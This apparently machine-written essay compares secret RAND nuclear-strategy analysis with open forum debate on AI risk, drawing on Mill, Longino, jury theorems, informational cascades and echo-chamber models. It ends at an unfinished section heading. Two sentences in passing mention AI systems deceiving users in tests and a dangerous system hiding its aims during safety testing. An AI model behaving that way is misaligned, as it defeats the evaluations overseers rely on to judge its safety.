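# Open online debate and classified strategic analysis as checks on reasoning about AI risk

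## Secret analysis, open argument and the claim that openness makes the difference

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war, or kill everyone. They disagree about how likely this is, how soon it could happen and what would prevent it, and they argue mostly in public, on internet forums and social media, in newsletters and in papers that anyone can download. The American civilians who worked out much of nuclear strategy in the 1950s, by contrast, wrote largely for readers with security clearances. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, and critics have long accused them of insularity. *Scientists At War*, an American Heritage history of RAND's founding, describes them as cut off from the rest of the world and convinced over time that the "RAND way" was the only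 legitimate way to think about the bomb.

If the same accusation is made against people who argue about AI, a natural reply is that it cannot fit them because their work is open. Three terms help to test this reply. *Classified analysis* is work that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read and criticise. *Open scrutiny* is criticism by anyone who cares to read a published argument, with its data and code where the authors release them. A *closed circle* is a group whose claims are, in practice, checked only by people who share its assumptions. Scholars who publish everything still form a closed circle if nobody else reads their work.

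### How RAND worked

RAND began in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit in 1948, helped by an interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force paid for most of its work until 1962. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, reports that the staff liked to call it "a university without students". RAND did have some real independence. When the Secretary of the Air Force tried to rein it in in 1962, RAND's president replied that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to shut it down, and the Air Force gave way.

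Visitors to RAND met a guard in the lobby and doors that opened only with a special pass, and the library had a top-secret section. In return for working under these rules, the analysts got wide access to the Air Force's operations, technology, intelligence and plans, according to *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), an anniversary volume by RAND's own staff. Hounshell recounts that secrecy also divided RAND internally, as the security rules on atomic research eventually cut its Nuclear Physics Department off from everyone else.

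RAND analysts first tried out ideas on their colleagues in internal papers. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) is stamped "For RAND Use Only" and carries an order not to cite it outside RAND. Wohlstetter and Hoffman called it a first and somewhat primitive look that still needed testing. An internal paper could have many readers. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thank more than thirty named colleagues for criticism and advice. These in-house readers were not always gentle. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst writing in the anniversary volume, recalled that people with new ideas had to get past sceptical specialists and a nervous management before they could start arguing with the Air Force.

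That last argument took place mostly in briefings, which the analysts gave to one group of officers after another, sometimes before they had written a full report. The client could also slow the process. In the late 1950s, a RAND team studied how a limited nuclear war might go and reached results that contradicted accepted opinion. According to RAND, the Air Staff delayed their release.

### The bomber-basing study

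RAND's best-known piece of classified analysis began in May 1951, when Charles Hitch, the head of its economics division, asked Albert Wohlstetter to look into where the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers, should put its overseas bases. Wohlstetter was 37, a logician by training who had spent the previous few years working in prefabricated housing. He worked with two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz.

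*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) describes the Air Force's existing plan. About 1,600 medium jet bombers of the B-47 type would sit on some thirty American bases in peacetime and move to about seventy bases abroad when war broke out. They needed the overseas bases because a B-47 could fly only about 1,750 nautical miles out and return, while even the most forward American bases lay 3,300 miles or more from the Soviet industrial heartland. The most forward overseas bases lay between 200 and 1,500 miles from Soviet targets.

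But bases close to the Soviet Union were easy for Soviet forces to reach, and by 1951 the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. So the team judged every arrangement of bases by four distances: to the targets, to good entry points through Soviet defences, to the source of supplies, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack. They then worked out how these distances jointly affected costs and the number of bombers lost in the air and on the ground.

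They compared four systems. Two based the bombers overseas in wartime, one at advanced bases and the other at less exposed ones, and both proved too vulnerable. The third flew the bombers from the United States and refuelled them in the air, which solved the vulnerability problem but cost so much that total striking power fell drastically. The fourth also flew them from the United States but landed them briefly at overseas bases to refuel. It did best because each bomber would spend only a small fraction of its time within reach of a surprise attack. The authors expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground under the old plan.

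This was unwelcome, because Congress had appropriated $3.5 billion for bases under the existing plan for fiscal year 1952 alone, according to Zarate and Sokolski (2009) in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, a historian of the Pearl Harbor attack. The team briefed officers for months, and many people looked for faults. Three RAND colleagues commented on a draft. A separate RAND team under R. L. Belzer investigated the danger to bombers inside the United States and confirmed that part of the results. The Air Staff prepared its own analysis, also Top Secret, dated September 1953. RAND's sequel to the basing study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), cites that analysis in a footnote.

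Robert Zarate's introduction to the collection says the Air Force came to accept the main conclusion in late 1953. Rowen, in the same volume, says it had accepted the advice and begun to carry it out by the end of 1955. The report of April 1954 already calls the old plan "formerly programmed", which favours the earlier date for the decision, if not for the building work. *Uptake* is a change in what authors or their readers believe or do because somebody made a criticism. The basing study looks like a clear case of uptake that happened entirely behind classification, although it is hard to establish that the criticism caused the change. Zarate credits the briefings, while Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the changes in the plan to the growing Soviet stockpile.

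In a 1968 letter to the historian Michael Howard, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter wrote that an unsound study "could not have survived" such detailed scrutiny by officers whose work and lives it affected. The officers knew about fuel, crews and runways, had strong reasons to want the study to fail, and could see the numbers. Their failure to discredit it is good evidence that it was sound on those subjects. It is much weaker evidence on whether Soviet leaders would ever want to launch such an attack, because a bomber commander had no special knowledge of that. RAND conceded in 1956 that its findings concerned what the Soviets could do and did not imply that they were about to do it.

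The same audience could also reject a study for reasons that had little to do with its truth. RAND's first big analysis of a bombing campaign, led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson, compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs and recommended many cheap, old-fashioned aircraft. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, hated it because they wanted a faster and better bomber. Hounshell calls the study a debacle on other grounds too, and describes RAND's long internal review of its methods afterwards. He also warns that treating the basing study as typical of RAND is like describing an elephant from its tail.

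### The essay without the secrets

In January 1959 *Foreign Affairs* published Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which presented to the public the case he had been making to officials. A longer version had come out as a RAND paper a few weeks before. The essay disputes the comfortable belief that neither side will attack because both have hydrogen bombs and an attack would be suicide.

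In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1959) argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, which he called the capability to "strike second", because bombs that the enemy can destroy on the ground deter nobody. To have that ability, a force must meet six requirements: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The attacker chooses the time and method of attack, and will choose those that make these requirements hardest to meet. Deterrence is therefore not automatic, and Wohlstetter concluded that the United States might not have it at critical moments in the 1960s.

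An ordinary reader could check some of this. Understanding the distinction between striking first and striking second requires no clearance, and some of the facts were public. In the longer version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) used congressional hearings to show that SAC's bombers averaged 31 flying hours in a month of 732 hours, or about four per cent. This refuted the widespread belief that a third of them were in the air at any moment.

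Readers could check other numbers only in part. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if the ten bombers stood at ten separate points, in extremely strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving. He said that he had allowed for the missiles' inaccuracy and unreliability, but he didn't give the values he used. A reader can still work backwards from his result. Ten thousand missiles spread evenly over ten shelters is a thousand per shelter. If each missile has the same independent chance *p* of destroying its shelter, the bomber survives with probability (1 − *p*)^1000, which equals one in a million when *p* is about 1.4 per cent. Wohlstetter's figure therefore rests on a fairly modest assumption about each missile, and a sceptic in 1959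 could have found this out with a table of logarithms.

The public could not check the actual state of the bases and the warning system, so they had to take the word of someone who had seen the files. This is *deference*, which means adopting a view because a trusted person or group holds it, without checking the reasons. Wohlstetter wrote that secrecy was a serious obstacle to widespread rational judgement on these matters. He added that some of the principal conclusions could rest on public information, though he was much better placed than his readers to know which ones.

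Anyone could weigh one objection without access to secret figures. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, whom the essay had criticised, replied in 1962 that Wohlstetter had never imagined himself as a Soviet leader actually ordering such an attack.

### Four kinds of error

Blackett and Wohlstetter disagreed about a judgement. The same literature contains other, very different kinds of mistakes, and there is no reason to expect one remedy to work equally well on all of them.

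A *slip* is an error in reasoning in which the conclusion does not follow from the premises. For example, some military writers argued that an attack was too risky for Moscow because the West was uncertain how accurate Soviet missiles were. But the Soviets might have known how accurate their own missiles were. Wohlstetter caught this error by reading the argument, and anyone else could have done the same.

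A *data error* is a false or missing fact. The columnist Joseph Alsop thought surprise attack nearly impossible because SAC had at least 400 bases in the NATO countries. Wohlstetter replied that this figure was too high by a factor of more than ten, which puts the true number under forty. Blackett's data error was less his own fault, because reading the published sources more carefully would not have prevented it. In a 1956 book he called it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, and he based his calculations on that. Hounshell relates that Bruno Augenstein of RAND, who had seen secret data on the new weapons, had recommended such missiles in a Top Secret report in February 1954.

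An *omission* is a factor that an analysis leaves out. Paxson's bombing study did not account for how little fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb, the United States had. An analysis can omit a factor this important even when all its numbers are correct and every step is valid.

Access to secrets can increase confidence more than accuracy. On 26 November 1941, an American Army staff conference judged that Japan was unlikely to attack soon because the hazards would be too great for it. Those present were reassured by how much they knew about Japanese plans. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor eleven days later. RAND retold the episode in 1956 as a warning about judging what an enemy will risk.

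### Where people argue about AI risk

Much of the early debate about AI risk took place on LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and much of the current debate still does. Anyone can read the site or open an account. Posts are often several thousand words long. Critics reply underneath, commonly by quoting a sentence and objecting to it, or write their own posts. Members vote posts and comments up or down, and votes count for more when they come from members whose writing has earned many votes. Comments also have a separate score that records whether readers agree. The EA Forum, which runs on the same software, serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put considerable money and labour into AI risk.

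Researchers tend to post technical papers on arXiv, a server whose moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. Criticism there usually comes in another paper, months later, or in referees' reports when the authors submit the work to a conference. The server keeps every version of a paper, so readers can compare the text before and after an objection. Newsletters are quicker and more personal, and their authors decide whose comments stay up. On social media, both leading researchers and people who have read only the headline can object within minutes.

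*Timelines*, forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, show this openness at its best. If a forecaster publishes the model behind a date, any reader can change one assumption and see how the date changes. Nobody without a security clearance could do that with the basing study. RAND restricted the study's 1956 sequel to "authorized persons or agencies" and forbade them to pass it on.

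However, a high score on a forum does not show whether readers checked an argument or only read it. Fifty people may have worked through the derivation, or they may have liked the conclusion and trusted the author.

### The argument from openness

The claim that openness protects the AI debate from the strategists' failings has four premises, though people seldom state all of them.

1. The nuclear strategists' errors lasted because outsiders could not inspect the work.
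2. Anyone can inspect arguments about AI risk.
3. People with relevant and independent knowledge do inspect them.
4. Authors and readers change their minds when someone shows them an error.

Therefore the charge of insularity made against the nuclear strategists does not carry over to people who argue about AI risk.

The first premise is a causal claim. The secret work contained errors, such as the belief in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the premise holds only if outside readers would have corrected them sooner. Blackett's mistake about the warhead gives the premise some support, since secrecy kept a very able critic from criticising usefully. The basing study gives some evidence against it, because critics with security clearances examined a cherished plan and the plan changed. And if the strategists went wrong mainly because they shared a patron and a set of assumptions,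 publishing their papers might have changed very little.

The second premise is true of the arguments themselves, near enough. It is less clearly true of the evidence on which they rest.

The third matters most, and its hardest requirement is that critics be independent. A critic who learned everything he knows about AI from the same few essays as the author may catch a slip, but he will probably share the author's omissions. Even independent critics can have no effect, for two reasons. In an *epistemic bubble*, the group does not hear outside views, as when an economist publishes a rebuttal in a journal that no one on the forum reads. In an *echo chamber*, the group hears outside views but has learned to distrust the people who hold them, so everybody reads the economist's rebuttal and attributes it to ignorance or a bad motive. More publishing might fix a bubble, but it could well make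 an echo chamber worse by supplying new examples of what outsiders get wrong.

The fourth premise concerns the uptake of criticism, which is harder to observe than the criticism itself. "The Delicate Balance of Terror" notes in a footnote that Alsop's views "have altered" since he wrote the lines it criticizes. Open debate may have changed his mind, but he may equally have changed it for reasons of his own, and the footnote does not show which. One way to get clearer evidence is an *adversarial collaboration*, a study that opponents design and carry out together to find out why they disagree, because both sides commit in advance to what would count as an answer.

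The premises also have to be true at the same time. If knowledgeable outsiders read the arguments but nobody listens to their responses, or if authors want correction but only their friends reply, the debate is still a closed circle, even though the public can read it.

The contrast between a secret field and an open one is too simple. RAND's staff published a great deal, and Hounshell describes a culture there that valued publishing. By 1961 bookshops carried Bernard Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age* and Herman Kahn's much-attacked *On Thermonuclear War* as well as Wohlstetter's essay. An Air Force magazine reprinted the essay with a note from its editor disputing the passages on conventional forces. When a General Smith raised concerns about what the essay implied for overseas bases, Wohlstetter answered him in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas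 Bases* and referred him to the longer version. But outside readers still could not see the underlying evidence.

AI companies withhold some of the evidence about how dangerous their systems are, and redact parts of some of the reports they release. A partial remedy is the *deep-access review*, an assessment by outsiders who may see a company's confidential evidence but may not publish all of it. These reviewers work more like Belzer's team at RAND or the Air Staff's committee than like commenters on LessWrong.

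## What theory says about open criticism and error

### Mill, Popper and the case for openness

The classic argument for open criticism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought most people were poor judges of most questions, but he argued that human opinion is still fairly sensible because people can correct their mistakes. Experience alone does not correct them, because people must also argue about what it shows. In Mill's view, anyone who suppresses an opinion removes a means of correction and implicitly claims to be infallible. We may therefore act on a belief with some confidence only if others have been free to attack it, and even the best-supported beliefs rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

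Mill thought that each side usually has part of the truth, and that the unpopular side has the part the majority has neglected. His case for hearing dissenters is therefore about omissions. He exempted mathematics, where there is nothing to say for the wrong side, which suggests that any competent colleague can catch a slip but that catching an omission takes someone who really disagrees. He considered hearing opponents' arguments from one's own teachers a poor substitute for hearing them from people who believe them, because only believers will do their utmost for an argument. Blackett's complaint about Wohlstetter also concerned an omission, that he had never put himself in a Soviet leader's place.

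Mill also considered an objection that a defender of RAND could have made, that ordinary people do not need to hear every difficulty as long as trained specialists hear them all and can answer them. His example was the Catholic Church, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to refute them, while the laity needed special permission that was hard to get. A clearance system divides readers in much the same way. Mill replied that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory if the objectors have no chance to show that it is not. His reply applies only partly to the bomber-basing study, because the officers who most wanted to refute it were in the room, though foreign critics such as Blackett were not.

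Karl Popper made a similar case for science. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he wrote that objectivity comes from scientists' "friendly-hostile co-operation", not from individual scientists trying to be objective. In this co-operation, scientists are free to criticise anything, including the work of authorities, and they avoid talking past each other by letting public experience settle their disputes. Popper counted an experience as public if anyone who takes the trouble can repeat it. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Mill thought criticism improves opinions, while Popper thought it eliminates false ones.

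Popper's requirement of repeatable experience is hard to meet in both fields. An engineer could measure how far a B-47 flew, and a researcher can measure how often an AI system deceives its users in a particular test, but nobody can repeat a nuclear war or a human extinction. Experiments therefore can't settle the last steps of the argument, from the measurements to the catastrophe, and those steps depend on the kind of discussion Mill described.

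Scientists often don't repeat each other's work even when they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they check only some results and accept many on trust. Its example is Andrew Wakefield's openly published 1998 claim of a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, which critics took twelve years to debunk.

### Longino's four conditions

Mill and Popper explained why a group needs criticism but said less about how to organise it. Helen Longino (1996) gave a more exact account in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*. She argued that data alone never settle which theory is right, because people need background assumptions to connect the two. Suppose an AI system behaves well in every safety test. One researcher takes this as evidence that it is safe, but another, who assumes that a dangerous system would hide its aims, thinks it is no evidence at all.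 If everyone in a group makes the same assumption, nobody notices it. Longino's remedy is criticism from people with different points of view, and she set four conditions for it to work.

There must be publicly recognised places for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. RAND's internal papers and briefings were places for such criticism, but they were not public, and a physicist without a clearance could not use them, however good his objection. A forum such as LessWrong easily meets the condition for assumptions and reasoning, but meets it much less well for evidence that belongs to a company.

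Longino also required uptake, meaning that a group must tolerate dissent and also change its beliefs over time in response to it. A secret institute may do better at this than a forum. The Air Force had to decide where to put its bombers, so its officers had a practical reason to find out whether the basing study was right. Someone who posts on a forum can ignore a comment and lose only some readers' respect. A forum does have the advantage that an unanswered objection stays on the page for anyone to find, whereas an objection in a classified memorandum may stay in a safe for decades.

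Longino's third requirement is a set of public standards, themselves open to criticism, that both sides can appeal to so that critics can show why their point matters. Members of a small institute can agree on standards easily, but they may never question them. Agreement is harder in a public debate about AI. An experimentalist may want a demonstration in a real system, a philosopher may accept a valid argument from plausible premises, and a forecaster may ask about the author's past record. Each can leave believing that the others failed to answer, which is the talking at cross-purposes that Popper thought shared experience would prevent.

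The last condition is equality of intellectual authority, which Longino later called "tempered" equality. It requires that agreement come from argument among all the relevant points of view, not from political or economic power or from shutting dissenters out. It does not give an untrained person an equal say on every question. A clearance system fails this condition almost by definition, since it selects people for loyalty and need to know. At RAND, one client also paid for most of the work. LessWrong lets anyone in, but its weighted votes give popular members more say. This would be a reasonable way to temper equality if votes went to people who turned out to be right, but they may go to people who said what earlier voters already thought.

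Mill observed that anyone who depends on other people's goodwill for a living can be silenced by opinion as effectively as by law. If the same few funders pay for much of the research on a subject, researchers have reasons to be careful about what they say, even if they are free to post whatever they like.

A forum could therefore satisfy all four conditions, but being open does not guarantee that it will. Bernard Manin's *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* argues similarly that, in politics, free speech and a diverse membership are not enough to bring opposing arguments into direct debate, and that somebody has to organise it. An institute's director can order such a debate, while on a forum it depends on two people choosing to have one.

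### How much is a crowd of critics worth?

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out the conditions under which a group judges better than its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, he assumed that the group chooses between two options by majority vote, that each member is right more often than not (competence), and that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely (independence).

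Suppose each judge is independently right 60 per cent of the time. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes 64.8 per cent. This rises to 75 per cent with eleven judges and about 98 per cent with 101. The result is encouraging for open debate because the majority becomes more reliable even though no judge is especially clever.

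Condorcet's jury theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 judges is right about 2 per cent of the time. When people have a long record on a type of question, we can check whether they are right more or less than half the time. We have no such record for whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a large majority is strong evidence for its view or against it.

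Independence is the more fragile assumption. Suppose that *n* people each make an estimate whose error has variance σ², and that the average correlation between any two errors is *r*. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent people it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 101 people and a correlation of 0.2, *m* is 101/21, or 4.8, so the 101 opinions carry about as much information as five independent ones. Adding more people hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 here.

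The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes, where correlation causes a similar loss. If 101 independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If some questions are much harder than others, with success rates following a beta distribution that gives a correlation of 0.2 between judges, the majority is right only about 67 per cent of the time. Five independent judges do about as well, with a correct majority 68 per cent of the time.

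Correlation between readers changes the comparison between RAND and a forum. Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked more than thirty colleagues for comments on their 1959 paper. If 31 readers have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to 4.4 independent readers, and a forum of a thousand people with the same correlation is equivalent to 5.0. If the 31 came from more varied backgrounds and had a correlation of 0.05, they would be equivalent to 12.4, well over twice the forum's figure. These correlations are only examples, and I know of no measurement for either group, but they show that the number of people who may read something is a very poor guide to how much independent checking it gets.

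Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between the premises of competence and independence. People become competent by studying the same evidence and learning from each other, but this also leads them to make the same mistakes. When the shared evidence is misleading, a competent reader is more likely to be wrong than an ignorant one, and a larger group of competent readers is more nearly certain to be wrong.

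### How rational people can follow each other into error

Strangers with different evidence can still form correlated opinions if they speak in turn and each hears the earlier verdicts. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, using a model in which nobody is lazy or wants to conform.

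Suppose a claim is true, but everyone starts out thinking it equally likely to be true or false. Each person receives a private hint that is right two times in three. People then endorse or reject the claim one at a time, each seeing the earlier decisions but not the earlier hints.

1. Ann goes first and follows her hint. She endorses the claim with probability 2/3.
2. Bob can work out Ann's hint from her decision. If she endorsed and his hint agrees, he endorses too. If his hint disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. After an endorsement from Ann, Bob therefore endorses with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6.
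3. Carol sees two endorsements. Together they outweigh any single hint, even allowing for the chance that Bob tossed a coin, so she endorses whatever her own hint was.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have endorsed anyway, so her decision tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in and does the same, and so does everyone after him.

This is an *informational cascade*, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence. The chance that Ann and Bob both endorse the true claim is 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. The chance that they both reject it is 2/9, and then everybody after them rejects it too. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, which leaves Carol in the same position as Ann. The group therefore settles on the right answer 5/7 of the time, or about 71 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Ann alone. If 101 people had published their hints and taken a vote, they would have been right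 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

The 71 per cent figure assumes that Bob tosses a coin in a tie. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), assumes instead that people follow their own hint, and its formula gives 80 per cent. In both versions, a cascade soon starts and almost all of the group's evidence goes unused. With the coin, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about one in 1,800.

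The 1992 paper uses its own submission to a journal as an example. A referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper will reasonably lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who hears of two rejections will lean further, even though the second rejection may have added no new information. A running score next to a forum post gives readers the same kind of information, as does a list of eminent signatories.

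If the best-informed person speaks first, and is even slightly better informed than the next, everyone follows that person and the group knows only what he knew. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch concluded that it might be better for the least informed to decide first, though they saw no reason to expect this to happen by itself. An institute could arrange that order, or ask its reviewers to write their comments before seeing anyone else's. On a forum, a famous member's comment often arrives early and stays at the top.

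However, cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. One new piece of public evidence, even if weaker than a single person's hint, can be enough to make people consult their own evidence again. In the 1992 paper's calculation, where hints are right three times in four, the crowd is following the right cascade by the thousandth person 81 per cent of the time if there is no public evidence. This rises to 86 per cent if an average of one extra hint becomes public along the way, and to 98 per cent with ten.

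The remedy is therefore to publish evidence and reasons as well as verdicts. It also helps to make the verdicts more finely graded. According to the 2021 review, if people can choose from a continuous range of actions, and small changes in belief change what they do, later observers can recover the evidence behind each action and the group eventually learns the truth. A forecaster who moves from 30 to 34 per cent reveals a small change in belief that a yes-or-no vote would hide. But this works only if forecasters move on their own evidence. Those who defer to a respected colleague can publish very precise numbers that reflect only his evidence.

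### Can a group communicate too much?

Sharing all evidence at once can make a group less reliable, although it seems like the remedy for a cascade, in which people see too little of each other's evidence. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, found a case of this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), which models scientists choosing between two methods. The scientists all know that the old method succeeds half the time, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist uses the method she thinks is better, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

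Suppose the new method is better, but the first few trials go badly by chance. If everyone sees all the results, everyone may give up on the new method, and then nobody will produce the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. If the scientists sit in a ring and each sees only her own results and her two neighbours', some of them will not hear the bad news, will keep trying the new method, and will eventually persuade the others to return to it. In Zollman's simulations, the ring found the truth more often than the fully connected group but took longer.

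Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), gives a real example. Early in the twentieth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. It came back only in the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that it was right. Zollman also found that stubbornness can help a group in the same way as poor communication. A fully connected group does well if its members start with strong and different opinions. Combining the two is worse than either alone, because the disagreement then lasts too long.

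Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They ran the model with many more settings and found that sparse communication helps only in a narrow range, where the group is small, each round produces little data, and the two methods are nearly equal. Outside that range, the connected group is about as reliable and is faster.

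These settings matter because the misleading early run that Zollman's ring protects against hardly ever occurs in large trials. Suppose the new method succeeds 51 per cent of the time. In a trial of 100 cases, there is about a 38 per cent chance that it will succeed in fewer than half of them and so look worse than the old one. In a trial of 10,000 cases, the chance is only about 2 per cent.

Research on AI risk resembles the difficult end of the range, at least on its largest questions, where evidence is thin and a mistaken consensus could stop people from working on a good idea. That is some reason to want several research groups that do not read all of each other's drafts, but it does not justify a secret institute. RAND's analysts circulated their drafts to each other and kept them from outsiders. In Zollman's terms, they were a small, fully connected group, which is the kind most likely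 to abandon a good idea too soon. A large forum where everyone reads the same few posts is also fully connected, but it has more people collecting results. In Zollman's model, a number of loosely linked groups would do better than either.

### Why critics do not break an echo chamber

All the models so far assume that people believe the evidence others show them. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, asked what happens when they don't. His *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) introduced the distinction between a group that does not hear outsiders and one that has learned to distrust them.

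A bubble can form unintentionally when people choose friends and websites for ordinary reasons and end up with a poor sample of opinion. They still trust outsiders as much as before, so the bubble ends when somebody shows them what they have been missing. In an echo chamber, members share beliefs that include reasons to distrust anyone who rejects those beliefs.

Even someone who reasons correctly can be unaffected by outside criticism. Suppose a member thinks a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, and an outside expert rejects it. If she believes that such experts reject 80 per cent of false claims and 20 per cent of true ones, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If she believes that they would reject the claim whether or not it was true, her confidence should stay at 80 per cent.

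Criticism can also strengthen the authority it is meant to weaken. Nguyen pointed out that a leader can warn followers that critics will attack, so that each attack confirms the leader's word. Suppose a follower is 60 per cent sure that her leader is reliable, and thinks a reliable leader's warnings come true 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable leader's 50 per cent of the time. When the attack comes, she should become 73 per cent sure of it.

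Nobody can check more than a tiny part of what they believe, so everyone has to trust somebody. Nguyen thought that members of an echo chamber have trusted the wrong people, often because of how they were brought up, and are not necessarily lazy or irrational. More facts will not help them. They would have to suspend their trust in everyone and rebuild it from the beginning, and he thought they are most likely to do this after coming to trust an outsider personally. His example is Derek Black, who grew up as a leading young white nationalist and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student began inviting Black to Friday dinners.

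Mill admitted that the freest discussion often makes sectarian feeling worse, because people reject a truth more violently when an opponent tells it to them. He still thought discussion was worth having for the sake of calmer bystanders who listen to both sides. This is probably the best defence of arguing in public with people who will not be persuaded. A public debate about AI risk could inform a civil servant who reads it even if none of the participants change their minds.

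Whether a group that distrusts outsiders is an echo chamber depends on why it distrusts them. It may have checked their work on questions where it could tell who was right, or it may have concluded that they are unreliable because they disagree with it. Distrust alone doesn't make a group an echo chamber, since physicists rightly distrust people who claim to have built perpetual-motion machines.

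### A secret institute and an open forum compared

The models predict different results for different kinds of error. The forum should be much better than the institute at catching slips in reasoning. If each reader has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a faulty step, at least one of thirty readers will notice it 79 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred will notice it more than 99 per cent of the time. No vote is necessary, because one person who finds the fault can show it to everyone else. Whoever has the data is better placed to catch data errors, and for secret facts that is the institute.

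Omissions are harder for both forums and institutes to catch. If no reader's background would lead them to think of the missing factor, adding more readers like them won't help. A forum should do better than an institute only to the extent that people with different backgrounds join, read carefully and get a reply.

The last kind of error is a *wrong conclusion*, a final judgement that is false. The two settings should fail in ways that an observer could tell apart. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch argued that conformity enforced by punishing dissent grows stronger the longer it lasts, while a cascade stays easy to overturn however many people join it. An institute with one powerful client should therefore tend towards stable errors. A forum whose members mostly follow each other's verdicts should reach agreement quickly, on little evidence, and reverse it just as quickly when a modest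 new result comes out. If opinion does not change even then, either the members had better reasons than the cascade model allows, or loyalty, money or distrust is keeping them from changing their minds.

Several assumptions behind these predictions are doubtful. In the cascade model, people see only each other's verdicts, but people on forums also give reasons, sometimes at great length. If readers work through those reasons, cascades should be rarer on forums than in the model, where one is almost certain to start. Experiments on social influence test how much people do this, and there is some evidence of deference among AI risk researchers.

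The basic models also assume that gathering evidence takes no effort. But carefully checking a long argument may take a week, and the 2021 review notes that people have less incentive to gather evidence when they can watch what others do. Each of a thousand potential critics may assume that another has already done the work. An institute can pay someone to do the checking, as RAND did when Belzer's team looked again at the danger to bombers inside the United States.

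Most of the models also assume that everyone wants the truth, but some philosophers have relaxed this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes models by Philip Kitcher in which scientists who want credit more than truth can still help find the truth if the community rewards them in the right way. This depends on a good chance that somebody will catch those who cheat. Openness raises that chance, which is an advantage that does not depend on the wisdom of crowds.

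Access to secret files can make each judge more accurate. The 101 correlated judges above were right about 67 per cent of the time, so one analyst who has read the files and is right 70 per cent of the time would outperform them. No model can show whether reading the files makes analysts that much more accurate or only more confident.

The scientists in Zollman's model learn by seeing whether their methods succeed. Nuclear strategists never saw whether their theory of surprise attack was true, and people who forecast an AI catastrophe will not get a second trial if they are right. Neither an institute nor a forum gets feedback on claims like these, but both get it on the claims that support them, such as how many missiles an enemy has built or how fast AI systems improve.

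## Declassified records of errors in secret nuclear analysis

If secrecy prolonged the nuclear strategists' errors, declassified files should contain mistakes that lasted because no outsider could see them. Three American cases are documented well enough to check. In the late 1950s, the intelligence agencies forecast a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, but it never materialized. For about half a century, war planners left fire damage out of their calculations of what nuclear bombs would destroy. In 1976, the CIA let a group of hawkish outsiders, known as Team B, challenge its secret estimates of Soviet strength.

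### The missile gap

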